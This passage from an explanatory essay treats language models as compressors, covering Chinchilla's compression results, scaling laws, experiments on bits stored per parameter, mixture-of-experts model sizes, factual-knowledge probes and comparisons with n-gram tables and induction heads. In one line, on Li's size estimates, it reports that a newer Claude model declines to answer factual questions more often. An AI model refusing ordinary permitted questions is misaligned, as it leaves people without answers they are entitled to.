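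(The abstract of the paper has 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla on images and speech, which doesn't match its own results table.)

Chinchilla beats every standard program on all three kinds of data if the model's size isn't counted. The text result probably overstates how well it compresses text, since its training data included Wikipedia. The image and speech results are more surprising because Chinchilla was trained almost entirely on text. Delétang and colleagues attribute them to in-context learning, in which the model picks up patterns in the data from the part of the 2,048 bytes it has already processed. The small transformer, which they trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

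A fixed table of counts from web text would also be of little use for pixels, but a program could instead count patterns in the images as it reads them. Gzip does something similar when it replaces repeated strings with references to earlier ones, and it compressed the images to 70.7% of their original size.

How well a model compresses text depends heavily on how close the text is to its training data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) halved the compressed size of chatbot-written text by adding small sets of weights they had trained on the relevant subject.

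### The weights are bigger than the file

An obvious objection follows from the last column of the table. The receiver can't decode anything without the model, and Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending one gigabyte of text uncompressed takes much less data than sending the model and the compressed text.

The size of the weights matters less for longer texts. Chinchilla saves 14.7 bytes more than LZMA2 on every 100 bytes, so the extra savings would equal the size of its weights after about 950 gigabytes of similar text. Developers train on much more than that. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B learned from about 18 trillion tokens and needed 2.5 bits per token on a mixed test text. A token stands for roughly 34 bits of raw text, so 18 trillion tokens are about 75 terabytes. At 2.5 bits each, they would shrink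 to 5.6 terabytes, and the weights would add only 0.14 terabytes. A large model could therefore compress its own training text even with its weights included.

Another reply is to avoid sending the weights. In sequential coding (also called prequential or online coding), the sender and receiver train the same model as the data is sent. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) describes the procedure with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice first sends the training program, including its random seed, so that both start with identical untrained networks. She codes the first batch of data with this network. This takes many bits, because an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs about 16.6 bits per token. Bob decodes the batch, both train on it, and Alice uses the improved network to code the next batch in fewer bits. At the end, Bob has all the data and can train the final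 model himself. The total message length is the size of the program plus the sum of the network's losses on the batches, in bits, with each loss measured before the network trains on that batch.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used sequential coding to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The code took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the size of the uncompressed labels, even though a network's weights would take up far more space than those labels. The sender and receiver must both do the whole training run, which takes so much computation that Delétang and colleagues did not use sequential coding with their large models.

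Sequential coding also suggests a way to estimate how much a model has learned. Suppose four batches of a million tokens each take 12, 7, 5 and 4.5 bits per token, and the final model would need 4 bits per token for all of them. The code takes 28.5 million bits in total, but coding all four batches with the final model would take 16 million. The difference of 12.5 million bits, about 1.6 megabytes, is an estimate of the information in the model, even if its weights fill gigabytes. On a graph of the loss during training, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level.

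*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this area but warns that the estimate is not rigorous. *Requential Coding* (2026) found a serious problem with it: random strings, images and text all led to similar estimates, although there is almost nothing to learn from random strings. The paper proposes another code, in which a model trains on data that models generate themselves. With this code, random and repetitive strings scored low, images scored higher, and text scored highest. Either method gives a size for what the model has learned as a whole, but it doesn't assign any of the bits to particular weights. (Experiments on how many bits each parameter can store approach the size question more directly.)

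### Scaling laws

Because the loss is a code length, formulas for how it falls with scale are formulas for how far text can be compressed. The usual one is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five numbers come from fitting the curve to actual training runs. E is the code length that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, which should be close to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra length due to the limited size of the model, and B/D^β is the extra length due to the limited amount of training text.

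Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised such curves in 2020 and concluded that developers with more computing power should mostly build larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow about as fast as the model, and trained Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

More recent measurements show what the formula looks like in practice. Yuan and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2, for which they give the same amount of training text:

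| Parameters | Bits per token | 2.04 + 1.37/N^0.25 (N in billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.674 | 3.67 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.272 | 3.28 |
| 7 billion | 2.886 | 2.88 |
| 72 billion | 2.518 | 2.51 |

The curve in the last column is a simple fit to their figures, which they don't report themselves. Four points are a weak test of a formula with three adjustable numbers, but the curve does illustrate the diminishing returns. At 72 billion parameters, the model's size accounts for 0.47 bits, and halving that would take 16 times as many parameters, or about 1.15 trillion. The remaining 2.04 bits combine E with the data term, since D doesn't vary here.

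Yuan and colleagues also report cases that N and D don't capture well. Two versions of Meta's Llama 4, with 109 and 400 billion parameters, both use only 17 billion for each token. The larger version predicts slightly better with the same computation per token, so neither the total nor the active parameter count is enough by itself. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved unevenly as it trained on more data, by only 0.05 bits per token between 1 and 2 trillion training tokens and then by 0.16 over the next half trillion. A smooth term like B/D^β can't produce such a jump. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the quality of the text varied.

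E also varies within English. Scheibner and colleagues found that code lengths were longer for poetry than for web pages. As context grew, the code lengths for poetry seemed to level off, while those for web pages kept falling. Any estimate of E therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much context the model can use.

### Syntax first, then facts

The formula describes how the loss falls but doesn't explain why. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar curve from the structure of the data. It starts from a two-part description of a text, made up of a model and the text's code under that model. For each limit on the model's size in bits, the Kolmogorov structure function gives the shortest possible length of the second part. No algorithm can compute this function, but its general behaviour is clear. A small model should capture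 patterns that occur in almost every sentence, such as grammar, because they save the most bits. A larger model also captures common facts, then rarer ones, until only noise is left.

Their syntax-knowledge model turns this into something they can calculate. To produce a sentence, it picks a piece of knowledge and then a way of expressing it. The grammar has a fixed size, but the knowledge keeps growing. Each new sentence draws on an existing piece of knowledge with a probability that rises with the number of earlier uses, or else introduces a new piece. This makes a few facts very common and most facts rare. For an ideal learner that has seen n sentences, the extra code length per sentence is then at most about

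a/n^(1−δ) + b/n

where δ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly new knowledge appears, and a and b depend on the complexity of the knowledge and the grammar. (This leaves out logarithmic factors.) If δ is 0.5, a hundred times more text reduces the grammar term by a factor of 100 but the knowledge term only by a factor of 10. Grammar soon stops mattering, and the slow progress on rare facts produces the long tail of the curve.

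Pan and colleagues tested this on data about made-up individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. As they had predicted, small networks learned facts about only the most frequent individuals, and larger networks also learned about rarer ones. Below a certain frequency, which depended on the network's size, a network got the facts wrong however long it trained. When all individuals were equally common, the power law disappeared. The loss stayed nearly flat as the networks grew, dropped sharply at a certain size, and then levelled off again.

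The power law in these experiments therefore came from the frequencies in the data, and transformers trained on other data did not produce it. Natural text may not divide so neatly into grammar and facts. The explanation doesn't depend on how a network stores information. A table of counts with limited space would improve in a similar way if it kept the most common entries first. Google's published n-gram counts, which left out rare word sequences, were roughly such a table. A smooth scaling curve is therefore not evidence that a network does more than count.

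### Compression and benchmark scores

Perhaps compression is still a sign of more general ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested this on 31 public models from different developers. They measured compression in bits per character, because the models split text into tokens differently, and gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens. They used web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, with about 100 million characters of each, and chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had seen it in training. They measured ability by average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics.

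The correlation between bits per character and the average score was −0.93, where −1 would mean that all models lie exactly on a falling line. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The text had to match the task. Compression of web pages predicted mathematics scores much less well than compression of mathematics papers did, and compression of code predicted general knowledge poorly.

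Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than the line predicted from their compression. Huang and colleagues left them out of that fit because the models had probably seen benchmark questions in training, which is reasonable but also makes the line look straighter. DeepSeek's programming models were above the line as well, and the researchers suspected special training data but couldn't check. They call the linear relationship a universal principle, which seems too strong for a study of 31 models from one period. Larger models with more training tend to be better at both compression and benchmarks, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

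It also covers only pretrained models. Yuan and colleagues tested 56 open models and found that the later stages of training make models worse at predicting ordinary text, and that the newest methods have the largest effect. A developer can therefore make a model more useful while worsening its compression. The relationship can't be checked for many current models because their developers release only the version after these stages.

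### Only the probabilities enter the loss

A high benchmark score or a small compressed file does not show how a model computed its probabilities. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to the actual tokens, so two networks with different weights can have the same loss, just as two different sets of word vectors can give the same predictions.

At each step, an arithmetic coder receives a list of probabilities and uses it to narrow its interval. If someone recorded Chinchilla's probabilities for every context in a Wikipedia article in a table, with one row per context, and connected the coder to that table instead of the network, the compressed file would be identical, bit for bit.

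## Size reports and storage experiments: how much fits into a trillion parameters

A table of recorded probabilities could replace Chinchilla on one article, but the network has to handle every possible context with a fixed set of weights. The size of those weights limits how much of the training text it can keep. Some developers publish their models' parameter counts and the amount of training text, and researchers have measured how many bits small networks can store per parameter. Together, these numbers give a rough estimate of how much detail training has to discard.

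### Mixture of experts

An ordinary transformer uses all the weights in every block to process each token. Many of the largest published models are instead mixtures of experts, in which most blocks have many small feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of a single feed-forward layer, and only a few experts run for each token.

Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe how their model chooses. A part of the network called the router has one vector for each expert. It takes the dot product of that vector with the token's current vector in the residual stream, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. The experts with the highest scores run, and the block adds their outputs to the stream:

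new vector = u + shared(u) + g₁ × expert₁(u) + g₂ × expert₂(u) + …

Here u is the token's vector, "shared" is an extra expert that runs for every token, and each g is a selected expert's score divided by the sum of the selected scores. Suppose a block has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the two with the highest scores run. The first gets a weight of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.4. The other two don't run for this token, but they may run for the next one.

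A router could easily send most tokens to the same few experts. To prevent this, training adds a small correction to each expert's score. The correction rises for experts that get too few tokens and falls for those that get too many. It affects which experts run, but not the weights of their outputs.

These models therefore have a total parameter count, which is how many parameters the developer has to store, and an active count, which is how many the model uses for one token. The *Kimi K2* (2025) report, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 384 experts per block, of which eight run for each token along with one shared expert. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token.

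Adding experts increases a model's capacity with almost no extra computation per token. In small-scale tests for *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's researchers kept eight experts active and varied the total. Models with 64 experts needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a loss of 1.5 as models with 384.

### Published sizes

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a later, larger Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters. For each token, the model selects 16 of its 896 experts and has 104 billion active parameters. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* report describes a model with 962 billion parameters, which the company rounds to a trillion. The table lists the developers' own figures.

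| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion, then 3.55 trillion more |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not on the model card |

The extra 3.55 trillion tokens for MAI-Thinking-1 come from a later phase, called mid-training, which concentrated on science, mathematics and code.

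Token counts are less comparable than they look because they depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, using a tokenizer that can merge several words into one token. The paper calculates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compared.

The counts also include different kinds of text. Kimi K2's training text includes passages rephrased by another language model, so some facts appear several times in different words. Arcee also trained its model partly on synthetic text. In pretraining, Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models and tried to remove any it had collected from the web.

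### Estimating the size of closed models

Most developers of closed models don't publish parameter counts. Outsiders can estimate a model's count from its speed and price, but they have to guess what hardware it runs on and how many requests it processes at once. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tried to estimate the count from how many obscure facts a model knows. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store the year, which takes up space in its parameters.

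The test had 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, and 1,311 remained after Li removed ambiguous ones. Many ask when an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one piece of their work. Li gave the test to 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of size. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds the size at which the line matches that model's accuracy.

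To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three, but some were much worse. The method predicted 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that Nvidia had trained further, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

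The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is about 3.5 trillion, with an interval from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Li warns that these intervals understate the uncertainty of estimates above a trillion, because only two of the open models used for calibration are that large.

The estimates also depend on how a model behaves when it is unsure. On Li's line, ten percentage points correspond to a factor of about 4.3 in size, so a model that often declines to answer will look much smaller than it is. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 trillion parameters, but for Opus 4.8 it is only 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more often, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

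I expect the line looks somewhat tidier than the underlying relationship, because Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty and dropped those that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong.

Li also found that, among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy much better than active parameters did, which suggests that experts store facts even though most of them are idle for any given token. Across 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models showed hardly any more factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. Developers made small models much better at reasoning over that period, but apparently did not increase the number of facts they hold.

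### Measuring bits per parameter

Li's method assumes that a parameter can store only a limited amount of information. This limit is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a network that completes a sentence correctly may have stored the sentence or may have inferred the ending from general patterns. Researchers avoid this problem by making up data that has few or no such patterns.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much networks can store in 2024, using biographies of invented people. If an invented person's birthplace is equally likely to be any of 256 cities, it carries 8 bits, and a network can reliably get it right only by storing it. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), their networks, based on GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact came up 1,000 times in training,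 but only about 1 bit when it came up 100 times.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no structure at all. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random token from that vocabulary takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no amount of general knowledge can shorten it. If a trained network gives the correct token a probability of 1/8, an arithmetic coder needs only 3 bits for it, and the other 8 must have come from the weights. The researchers added up these savings over the whole training set:

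bits stored = bits in the random data − bits needed to encode it with the trained network

Morris and colleagues trained small networks, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of sequences. The total information a network stored rose at first, then levelled off even as the data kept growing. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, which is about 36,000 complete sequences, or 3.65 bits per parameter. They estimate that this kind of network generally stores about 3.6 bits per parameter.

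Those networks used 16 bits for each parameter. Doubling this to 32 bits raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store data. Both figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might find weights that store more.

Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn a given set of facts perfectly. Each fact had three parts, like "Paris, capital of, France", but they chose the third part at random. Given the first two parts of any fact in the set, the network had to rank the correct third part above every other possibility. They tried many training settings for each network and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data.

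Their main result looks very different from the earlier ones, because the network's width (the length of its internal vectors) only had to grow with the logarithm of the number of facts. A single block with a width of 19 and 4,617 parameters was enough for 49,920 facts. The facts involved 16,640 entities, so each fact carried about 14 bits and all of them together about 700,000. That would be 152 bits per parameter, which can't be right because each parameter takes up at most 32 bits.

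The embedding table explains this. It has a vector of 19 numbers for every entity, so counting it adds about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total, and lowers storage to about 2.2 bits per parameter. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all their sets of at least 1,560 facts.

Another of their experiments suggests that the facts don't have to be in the embeddings. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the embedding table, and increased the relations from 1 to 96. The smallest width that worked rose from 6 to 45. Using their formula for the size of a block, this comes to about 2.2 bits per parameter before the change and 1.8 after, even though most of the parameters were in the embeddings before and in the block after.

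A parameter count can be misleading unless we also know how much information each parameter holds. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorise N facts, so about a million parameters could memorise a trillion yes-or-no facts. But those facts still take a trillion bits to store, so each parameter would have to hold about a million bits.

### Why the figures differ

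| Study | Data | Times each item came up | What counted as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li | invented biographies | 100 or 1,000 | information in the facts learned | about 1 or 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | at least 256 | bits saved in encoding | about 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random three-part facts | up to 40,000 | every fact ranked first | 2.04 to 2.19 |

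Repetition alone doubled the first figure. It also affects the second study, where every network trained for the same number of steps, so each sequence came up less often in a larger set. With 8 million sequences, each one came up about 256 times, and the network had stored noticeably less by the end of training than networks trained on smaller sets. But repetition can't explain why the third study found a lower figure than the second, because the third study allowed the most repetition.

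Different definitions of "stored" probably explain part of that gap. Morris and colleagues counted partial knowledge, so a network that had narrowed a token to eight candidates got credit for 8 of its 11 bits. Basareh and colleagues failed any network that got a single fact wrong. Their rule was more generous in another way, because a fact counted in full even if the correct answer was only slightly more probable than the others.

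The data differ as well. A biography is written in sentences, so the network also has to learn how the sentences work, and names may be split into several tokens. A random sequence has up to 64 tokens to predict, while a three-part fact has one. Basareh and colleagues suggest how vocabulary is treated as another possible cause. No experiment has varied all of these factors on the same network, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

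Training settings can also change the result. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, the size of the block had to grow faster than the number of facts. In some of their data, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. Fully tuned networks used this redundancy and needed less width than for random facts, but networks with limited tuning needed just as much.

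### The storage sum

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store

10¹² × 2 bits = 2 × 10¹² bits = 250 gigabytes

10¹² × 3.6 bits = 3.6 × 10¹² bits = 450 gigabytes

The size of the training text depends on how many bytes each token represents. With their own tokenizer, Sirovatka and colleagues measured 4.84 bytes per token for English web text, 3.98 for French and 3.67 for worked-out reasoning. At 4 bytes per token, Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens take up 62 terabytes, about 140 to 250 times what its weights could store. MAI-Thinking-1's text takes up 134 terabytes, about 310 to 560 times what its weights could store. A lossless infini-gram index of Kimi K2's text would take up 108 terabytes.

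Raw text is repetitive, so its compressed size is a fairer comparison. At 2.5 bits per token, the rate that Yuan and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B, Kimi K2's training text would shrink to about 4.8 terabytes. This is roughly the detail that a good model can't predict from general patterns, and 450 gigabytes is about 9% of it. Even if every bit of a trillion 16-bit weights could be used for storage, they would hold only 2 terabytes, so most of the detail must be lost whatever the exact number of bits per parameter.

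The figure of 250 to 450 gigabytes is much less certain, because it is extrapolated from much smaller networks. The largest networks in the random-token experiments had 20 million parameters, 50,000 times fewer than a trillion. Basareh and colleagues used even smaller ones. All of these networks were also dense, meaning every parameter was active for every token.

In a mixture of experts, it isn't obvious whether to count all the parameters or only the active ones. If only the active ones mattered, Kimi K2 could store between 8 and 15 gigabytes. Li found that total parameters predict factual knowledge better, which is a reason to use the total. But this doesn't show that an expert, which trains only on the tokens the router sends to it, stores as many bits per parameter as a small dense network.

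Most facts on the web also don't come up 1,000 times. At the rate for 100 repetitions, the trillion parameters would store 125 gigabytes, and many facts appear less often than that. *Kimi K2* states that a single pass over a text isn't enough to absorb the knowledge in it. Rephrasing the text between repetitions helped in one of the paper's tests. Training ten times on the same encyclopedia text led to 23.8% correct answers on a set of factual questions, while training once on each of ten rephrased versions led to 28.9%.

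Some models now store each parameter in fewer bits than the networks in these experiments did. According to its model card, *Kimi K3* uses a format with 4 bits per weight. Storing 3.6 bits in such a weight would use 90% of its capacity, and no one has shown that training can achieve this. A real model's parameters also have to hold what it needs for grammar, arithmetic and programming, which experiments with random data don't measure.

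### When the text no longer fits

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text to see what a network does when it reaches its storage capacity. They used 64-token passages from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and removed all duplicates.

To tell memorised passages from predictable ones, the researchers compared each network with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller network needs only 150, the smaller network must have stored information specific to that passage, and the 50-bit difference counts as memorised. If the smaller network needs more bits than the reference model, none of the passage counts as memorised.

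The networks memorised more as the researchers added text, until the text held more information than the network could store. This happened at around 100,000 passages, depending on the size of the network. After that point, memorisation of individual passages fell. Predictions of new text became worse just before that point and then started to improve, a pattern known as double descent.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a network without room for each passage has to share information between passages, and that this sharing lets it generalise. The pooled model of the toy corpus did the same on a tiny scale. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If the storage calculation is even roughly right, a model like Kimi K2 was trained on far more text than it can store.

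### What survives

The simplest test for verbatim memory is to give a model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it reproduces the rest. Morris and colleagues used the first 32 tokens of each passage and checked whether the network's most probable continuation matched the other 32 exactly. With very small training sets, the network reproduced every passage. As the sets grew, the rate fell and then levelled off above zero, at almost the same rate as for passages the network had never seen.

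For the largest sets, a correct continuation was no evidence that the network had stored the passage, since some text is predictable enough to complete without having seen it. But this result applies to passages that each occur once in the training data. A famous speech or a software licence may occur on thousands of web pages, and the effect of repetition in the biography experiments suggests that a model would store much more of such a text.

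Li's questions show how unevenly models lose facts. Li compared the share of 140 models that recognised each computer scientist with the number of citations to that person's work. On average, the models recognised 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations and 59% of those with at least 10,000. Individual cases varied widely. Every model recognised one researcher with about 3,000 citations, who is known for the widely used FlashAttention algorithm, but only 18% recognised another with 24,000.

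The models can also learn one fact about a thing but not another. For institutions and places with entries in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, they got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, with entries in five or fewer, the rates were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that people often mention a famous bridge by name but rarely say when it opened, so its fame does little to help a model learn the date.

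The models often filled in the missing dates with wrong ones. They gave wrong answers to between 37% and 47% of questions about years, compared with less than 1% of questions about capitals. Almost any four-digit number looks like a reasonable year, so a model that has learned how such sentences usually go can supply a date it never stored.

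## Behavioural comparisons: how far count tables describe trained models

When a language model gives a plausible but wrong opening year for a museum, it behaves roughly like a count table with backoff. The table has no entry for the museum, so it drops the name and predicts whatever usually follows "opened in". Researchers can test how far this resemblance goes without looking at any weights, by giving the network and the table the same context and comparing the probabilities they assign to every token.

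### Keep, drop or ignore

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, made this comparison with a much more flexible set of tables than ordinary backoff uses. Each rule specifies, for each of the last few tokens of the context, whether to keep the token, drop it as if it weren't there, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. The probabilities come from counting what followed the resulting pattern in the training text, just as infini-gram's come from counting what followed its longest match.

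In the toy corpus "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat", the context "the dog" gives these predictions:

| Rule | Pattern | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both words | the dog | sat 1 |
| Keep "the", drop "dog" | the | cat 2/3, dog 1/3 |
| Keep "the", wildcard for "dog" | the + any word | sat 2/3, ran 1/3 |

The wildcard rule gives "ran" a probability of 1/3 after "the dog", just as the pooled model did, although "ran" never follows "the dog" in the corpus. So a rule made entirely of counts can generalise a little, though crudely, by treating all words that followed "the" as interchangeable. With patterns of up to seven tokens, there are 378 different rules.

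Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For every token in a sample of held-out text, he computed every rule's prediction and picked the rule whose prediction was closest to the network's. He then checked whether that rule and the network gave the highest probability to the same token, which is called top-1 agreement.

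| Rules to choose from | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff only, so no choice | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Keep the last few tokens, up to seven | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Keep or drop each token | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Keep, drop or wildcard | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The networks predicted the actual next token only about 70% of the time on TinyStories and 55% on Wikipedia, so the rules must have matched some of their mistakes. In one held-out story, the text continues "Roxy loved to climb", but the network and the best rule both predicted "play". That rule matched a full stop, any token, and then "loved to", so it effectively predicted what characters in these stories usually love to do.

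Agreement on the top token is a fairly loose test. Making the best rule's full list of probabilities match the network's would require moving an average of 27% of the probability to other tokens on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia.

### Picking the rule afterwards

Suppose a network gives "sat" 0.7 and "ran" 0.3 after "the dog". The wildcard rule is off by 0.03 for each word and the exact match by 0.3, so the wildcard rule is the best description. If another network gives 0.95 and 0.05, the exact match is best. The corpus is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which rule fits best until we see the network's output.

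Nguyen calls his results a description of the predictions, not an explanation. An explanation would require predicting in advance which rule fits a given context, and saying why. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025), a paper on how transformers choose between patterns in a prompt, likewise notes that the mechanism for selecting among Nguyen's rules remains unexplained.

The table's first two rows give some idea of how much the choice contributes, because they use the same counts. Backoff always takes the longest context with a match, while the second row takes whichever length comes closest to the network's output, and this alone adds about nine points on both datasets. The lower rows add new kinds of rules, but also more chances to match by luck. At the extreme, a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its token with certainty, would reach 100% without describing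 anything about the network. Nguyen checked for this by also comparing the full distributions, where such rules would do badly, and found that the fit kept improving as he added rules.

Still, the backoff row is the fairest measure of how well counts predict a network, because anyone could compute its predictions before running the network. A better fixed rule, such as Kneser-Ney smoothing, might score higher, but he left such rules out for simplicity.

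Larger networks weren't much harder to describe. On Wikipedia, going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the network's accuracy from 50% to 55%, while agreement with the best rule stayed at 64% to 65%. These networks are small by current standards, though, and Nguyen expects the leading models to go well beyond such rules, for instance when someone asks for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

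### Simple statistics first

The fit also changes during training. Early on, the TinyStories network moved closer to all the rules. Later it moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept getting closer to those that use six or seven.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar order in more than 1,400 snapshots of networks with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including some that used Mamba and RWKV, which aren't transformers. They compared each network's probabilities for words with n-gram probabilities computed with infini-gram. The correlation with single-word frequency peaked first, then the one with pairs, and so on up to runs of five words. This is roughly what one would expect from gradient descent, since word frequencies help with every prediction, while a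 particular run of five words helps only where it occurs.

They also tried to predict the networks' probabilities from a weighted sum of three quantities: the word's frequency, its five-word probability, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it. The fit was best early in training, when the sum explained 98% of the variance but the networks had learned little besides word frequency. It then worsened, most of all in the largest networks, but after the first 128 training steps the sum always explained at least half of the variance.

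Half is a lot for three simple quantities, especially as the test sentences weren't in the training data, but it doesn't show that the networks contain counts. The same words are common in almost any English text, so any good predictor of English will correlate with a frequency table. The fit hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues took the counts from a corpus the network hadn't trained on, which suggests that much of the fit reflects English in general.

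### Counting within the prompt

All these tables come from the training text, so they don't contain a name that a user has just invented. A model can still repeat that name a few lines later. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that makes this possible. Finding it requires looking inside the network, but what it does is easy to describe in terms of counts.

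An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Suppose the prompt is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

- At every position, the first head copies the previous token into the residual stream. The vector at "sat" now also carries the information that "cat" came before it.
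- At the last "cat", the second head's query matches keys that carry "cat" as the previous token. It therefore attends to "sat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues identify these heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. A stored table of n-grams would be useless for predicting the repeated tokens, because the training text is very unlikely to contain the same random sequence.

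If the current token occurred several times, an ideal induction head averages over what followed. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) writes this as a ratio of two counts:

P(b after a) = times b followed a in the prompt / times any token followed a in the prompt

This is one row of a contingency table, except that the network recomputes the row for each prompt and stores it only in its activations.

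Prompts are short, so longer contexts rarely have exact matches, and the problem of empty cells returns. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same two-layer mechanism can also use partial matches. In the simplest case, the mechanism gives each earlier position a weight of e^(β × m), where m is the number of context tokens that match and β depends on the size of the attention weights.

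For example, suppose the prompt ends in "the dog", and earlier it contained "the dog sat" once and "the cat ran" twice. Counting only these three passages, with β = 1, "sat" gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and "ran" gets 2 × e ≈ 5.4, so their probabilities are 0.58 and 0.42. With β = 3, they are 0.91 and 0.09, which is closer to strict counting. The result resembles interpolation in older n-gram models. A marker token at the start of the text can also add a small constant to every count, so no token has a count of zero.

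D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences whose probabilities changed from one sequence to the next, so memorising the probabilities did not help. The trained networks showed the attention patterns that the proof predicts. In a similar experiment, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) found that networks first learned to count single tokens in the prompt, then pairs, then triples, with long plateaus and sudden improvements between stages.

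The evidence is weaker for large models that write ordinary language. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training, just as networks suddenly get much better at using a long context. Disabling the heads in small networks removed much of that ability, but for large ones the evidence was mainly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled induction heads in three language models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way to use the prompt. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

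### Predicting errors from the objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared models with their training task instead of with a count table. They asked what mistakes to expect from any system that learned to predict web text, then looked for them in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

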